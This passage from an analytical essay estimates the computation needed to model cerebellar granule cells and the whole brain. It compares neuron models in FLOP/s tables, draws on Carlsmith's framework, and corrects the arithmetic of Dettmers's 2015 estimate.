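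That slowdown is a poor measure of how much computation granule cells require. At its peak speed of 11.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the computer could have performed about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations for each simulated second, or nearly 100 million per neuron. At 17 operations per update, the equations for one cell would take only 170,000 operations per simulated second, even with the very short time step. Large simulations also have to add up synaptic signals, move data in and out of memory and send spikes between processors, and they rarely run close to a computer's peak speed.

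The simulated granule cells produced an effect that physiologists often attribute to complicated cells. Under steady input, different cells fired bursts at different times, so the set of active cells changed gradually over two seconds, as timing a movement requires. These differences in timing came from random connections with Golgi cells, not from complex mechanisms inside each granule cell.

At rest, the model's Golgi cells fired only 0.1 times a second, compared with 2 to 25 times in rodents, and its synapses could not learn. The model shows that simple cells can produce such patterns, but these inaccuracies make it weak evidence that real cells produce them in the same way.

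Other simulations are far more detailed. *Cellular-resolution mapping uncovers spatial adaptive filtering at the rat cerebellum input stage* describes a model of the granular layer with about 400,000 neurons and a time step of 0.025 milliseconds. It updates 40 times as often as a model with a 1-millisecond step, and each update takes more computation. This detail is useful for investigating ion channels and synapses, and *Real-Time Simulation of a Cerebellar Scaffold Model on Graphics Processing Units* suggests more elaborate cells for studying how calcium signals spread. But these uses don't show that a simulation needs the same detail to perform the cerebellum's function.

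### Whole-brain totals

The next table shows how the choice of model affects the total for the brain. It assumes 60 billion granule cells, which is between the fractionator counts for women and men, and 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum. It counts only the operations needed to update each neuron and determine whether it fires. The last column limits each granule cell to 13 operations per millisecond but leaves the other neurons unchanged.

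| Cost of one neuron | 60 billion granule cells (FLOP/s) | 17 billion other neurons (FLOP/s) | Total at the same cost (FLOP/s) | Total with the limit (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 operation per 10 milliseconds | 6 × 10¹² | 1.7 × 10¹² | 7.7 × 10¹² | 7.7 × 10¹² |
| 13 per millisecond | 7.8 × 10¹⁴ | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1,200 per millisecond | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 9.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ |
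| Seven-layer network | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²⁰ |

As an illustration, Carlsmith applies the seven-layer network to a round figure of 10¹¹ neurons, which gives 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Applying it only to the neurons outside the cerebellum gives 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about six times less. The reduction would be fivefold if the starting figure were the actual count of 86 billion neurons.

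When the cortical neurons require this much computation, the choice among reasonable granule cell models hardly changes the total. Granule cells would add about 0.0002% at 13 operations per millisecond, and only 0.02% at 1,200. Leaving out the multiplier for granule cells therefore makes very high estimates several times lower, but they remain high.

Granule cells matter much more in low estimates of brain computation. Carlsmith considers it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match what the human brain can do. Running Izhikevich's model for every granule cell would use 78% of that, while the model that needs the least computation would use 0.6%. For an estimate near 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, whether granule cells need updating every millisecond matters more than any dispute about their ion channels.

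Estimates based on synapse counts can miss the computation needed to decide whether a granule cell fires. If each of the cell's four mossy fibres fires ten times a second and each spike takes 1 to 100 operations, the synapses need 40 to 4,000 FLOP/s. Checking every millisecond whether the cell fires takes 13,000 FLOP/s. Carlsmith notes that one might expect synapses to dominate the computation, because the brain has thousands of them for every neuron, but granule cells are an exception.

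Most of those checks may be avoidable. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested to Carlsmith that a model could collect inputs over several steps and then compute the output for the whole period. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar appears to count operations only when a neuron fires, at 1,200 per spike. Yamaura and colleagues cite resting rates of 0.12 to 1.9 spikes a second for rodent granule cells. At those rates, Sarpeshkar's method gives between 9 × 10¹² and 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for all 60 billion granule cells, although active cells would require more.

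These totals leave out the Purkinje cells, so none of them is an estimate for the whole cerebellum. A seven-layer network with one input for each of a human Purkinje cell's roughly 500,000 synapses would need about 4.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s for its first layer alone. Thirty million such cells would need about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or 40% of the figure for all the neurons outside the cerebellum. This calculation extends the method well beyond the cell it was designed to copy, but it shows that a low value for granule cells is compatible with a high one for the circuit they supply.

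### Dettmers's estimate

In a 2015 blog post, Dettmers estimated that the brain performs at least 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s and wrote that the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computation. He compared each neuron to a convolutional network, an artificial network that slides small filters over its input. He modelled a granule cell as a 3 × 4 × 5 filter (three branches on each of four dendrites, over five time steps) with about 15 synapses, because each mossy fibre contacts the cell at three or four points. He modelled a Purkinje cell as a 10 × 1,000 × 5 filter with about 100,000 synapses.

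The final total does not use these descriptions. It is the product of 86 billion neurons, 200 updates a second, 10,000 synapses, five time steps for the synapses, 250 dendritic branches and five time steps for the branches. This assigns 1.25 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to every neuron, as if each granule cell had 10,000 synapses. The post's 50 billion granule cells therefore account for 58% of the total. The product also implies 860 trillion synapses in the brain, although the post puts the number at about 10 trillion.

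Putting the post's own description of a granule cell into the same formula gives

200 × 15 × 5 × 12 × 5 = 900,000 FLOP/s,

which is about 14,000 times lower. All 50 billion granule cells would then need 4.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. By the same method, the post's 100 million Purkinje cells would need 5 × 10²⁰, so any claim that the cerebellum dominates the brain's computation would depend on them.

A more basic objection is that the formula multiplies synapses by branches, even though each synapse is on only one branch. A model can process each synapse on its own branch and then combine the branches' results, so the formula should add the two operation counts instead of multiplying them. The two factors of five for time are also unnecessary if the model stores the cell's current state, because that state already reflects earlier inputs.

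With these corrections and ten operations for each nonlinear step, a granule cell with 15 synapses and 12 branches takes 15 + (12 × 11) + 10 = 157 operations per update, or about 31,000 FLOP/s at 200 updates a second. This is close to the 36,000 FLOP/s for a cell with slow excitation and depression, even though the corrected formula treats all 12 branches as separate. The same formula gives an average neuron about 2.6 million FLOP/s, so the total for 86 billion neurons falls to about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

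Dettmers calls the original figure a lower bound because it leaves out changes in proteins and gene activity, among other things. Such changes can be important without requiring much computation. Carlsmith's test is whether a process affects the signals a cell sends to other cells. If a change in gene activity alters a granule cell's excitability over several hours, a model can represent this by occasionally adjusting one number.
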